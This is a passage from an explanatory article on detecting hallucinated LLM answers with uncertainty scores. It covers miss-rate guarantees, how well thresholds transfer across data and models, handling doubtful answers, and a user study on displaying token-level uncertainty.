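The guarantee holds for any model and any score, including a badly calibrated one. Unlike the Calibrated Entropy Score's guarantee, it doesn't assume that tokens are independent. But it doesn't limit false alarms. A score no better than guessing would meet the 10 percent target by flagging about 90 percent of correct answers as well.

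The guaranteed miss rate is also an average. A different set of 99 false answers would give a different threshold, and the true miss rate would usually be between about 7 and 13 percent. The rate can also differ between topics, so a service might miss 2 percent of false dates and 30 percent of false names. The false answers it misses are those the model gave most confidently, which users may be least likely to question.

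The main assumption is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the labelled and new false answers is equally likely. This assumption fails if users start asking different questions or the provider updates the model. Wrong labels also undermine the guarantee.

### Moving a threshold to new data or a new model

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, measured how far a threshold misses its target recall, the share of false answers it is meant to catch, when the data change. They tested 19 methods on answers from Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini. For each target, they set a threshold on 500 answers and applied it to 1,000 others, then averaged the gap between target and actual recall over all targets from 0 to 1.

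The table shows this average gap for Llama 3 8B on test questions from TriviaQA. LARS is a small transformer trained on the question, the answer's tokens and their probabilities.

| Source of the threshold | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | Grade-school math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | 0.030 | 0.093 | 0.103 |
| MARS | 0.035 | 0.025 | 0.077 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.035 | 0.065 | 0.073 |
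| LARS | 0.035 | 0.117 | 0.130 |
| P(True) | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.255 |

A gap of 0.10 means that a threshold meant to catch 80 percent of false answers might catch 70 or 90 percent. All five methods were reliable when the threshold was set on other TriviaQA questions, but P(True) and LARS were much less reliable when it was set on math problems. With GPT-4o-mini, the gap reached 0.289 for LARS but stayed at or below 0.055 for mean log-probability in all three cases.

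These figures understate the practical problem because they measure recall, which doesn't depend on how often the model hallucinates. If the new questions are also easier, fewer answers will be hallucinated, and precision can fall sharply even when recall stays on target.

The wording of the prompt can matter too. Earlier conversation and typing errors had little effect on most methods, but an instruction to answer confidently made many of them worse at ranking answers. The drop was largest for token-probability methods with GPT-4o-mini. A developer who changes a service's system prompt should retest the detector.

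Bakman and colleagues set separate thresholds for each model, so their results don't show how well a threshold chosen for one model works on another. The large differences in calibration between base and instruction-trained versions of the same model suggest that a reused threshold would often fail. Setting a new threshold after every model update is safest.

Between updates, a sudden change in the share of flagged answers is a warning sign that needs no labels. A service should also have people check a random sample of unflagged answers, because they can't measure how many errors the detector misses by checking only the flagged ones.

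### What to do with a doubtful answer

The simplest response to a high uncertainty score is to withhold the answer. On a set of math word problems, Bouchard and Chauhan found that Gemini 1.0 Pro's accuracy rose from 70 to 85 percent when they kept only answers with a token-probability confidence above 0.6. A strict threshold can raise accuracy by blocking most of the answers, however, so the share of answers withheld matters too. In the base-rate example, accuracy rises from 90 to 96 percent, but a quarter of the questions go unanswered.

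Another option is to retrieve a source and have the model answer again. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest retrieval when the model lacks knowledge, and abstention when the question is ambiguous or has several valid answers. Token probabilities can be spread out in either case, so the score alone doesn't indicate which response is suitable. The new answer needs its own threshold, because detectors developed on answers from memory can fail on answers based on a supplied passage.

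Human review suits services where errors are serious and reviewers can determine whether an answer is correct. Bouchard and Chauhan recommend sending reviewers the low-confidence answers instead of a random sample. In the base-rate example, reviewers would find 28 errors per 100 flagged answers, compared with 10 per 100 chosen at random. If reviewers have time for only 100 answers a day, the service can send them the 100 with the lowest confidence.

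### Showing uncertainty to users

A service can also show every answer and mark the doubtful parts, so users can decide what to check. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 university graduates who did not work in medicine. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions with help from responses that GPT-4o-mini had written in advance, half of which were wrong. They could follow links or search the web before answering.

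The researchers divided the participants into four groups of 48. All the groups saw the same responses, but with different information about uncertainty:

- The first group saw none.
- The second saw individual words shaded red according to their token probabilities.
- The third saw a diagram of the reasoning steps, with an uncertainty score for each.
- The fourth saw one score for the whole response.

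The scores for reasoning steps and whole responses came from asking the model to state its uncertainty, so only the word shading was based on token probabilities.

| | No uncertainty shown | Words | Reasoning steps | Whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 73.0% | 66.9% | 65.7% |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 64.8% | 64.6% | 61.7% |
| Confidence in own answer, from 1 to 5 | 4.25 | 4.16 | 3.96 | 4.09 |

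Highlighting words made people agree with the AI more often, but none of the differences in the accuracy of their answers was statistically significant. Highlighting also did not significantly change how much more often people agreed with correct responses than with wrong ones.

One possible reason is that most words in a fluent response have a high probability, so a wrong answer with only a few red words may look reassuring. The researchers also averaged the log-probabilities of each word's tokens, which can make a doubtful name look more certain than it was. Some participants said the shading helped them decide what to check, but opinions were more divided on it than on the other two displays.

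Scores for reasoning steps made people less confident in their own answers. People also checked those answers elsewhere less often, searching the web on 25 percent of questions instead of 34 percent. They followed fewer links too, though the paper gives conflicting figures for how many.

The displays differed in appearance and in how the researchers obtained the scores, so the study doesn't show that the level of detail caused these effects. It also didn't test shading based on calibrated probabilities or limited to names, dates and other checkable facts. Better calibration alone might not solve the problem. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), which proposes a way to recalibrate instruction-trained models, warns that improved confidence scores may lead users to trust answers that are still wrong.
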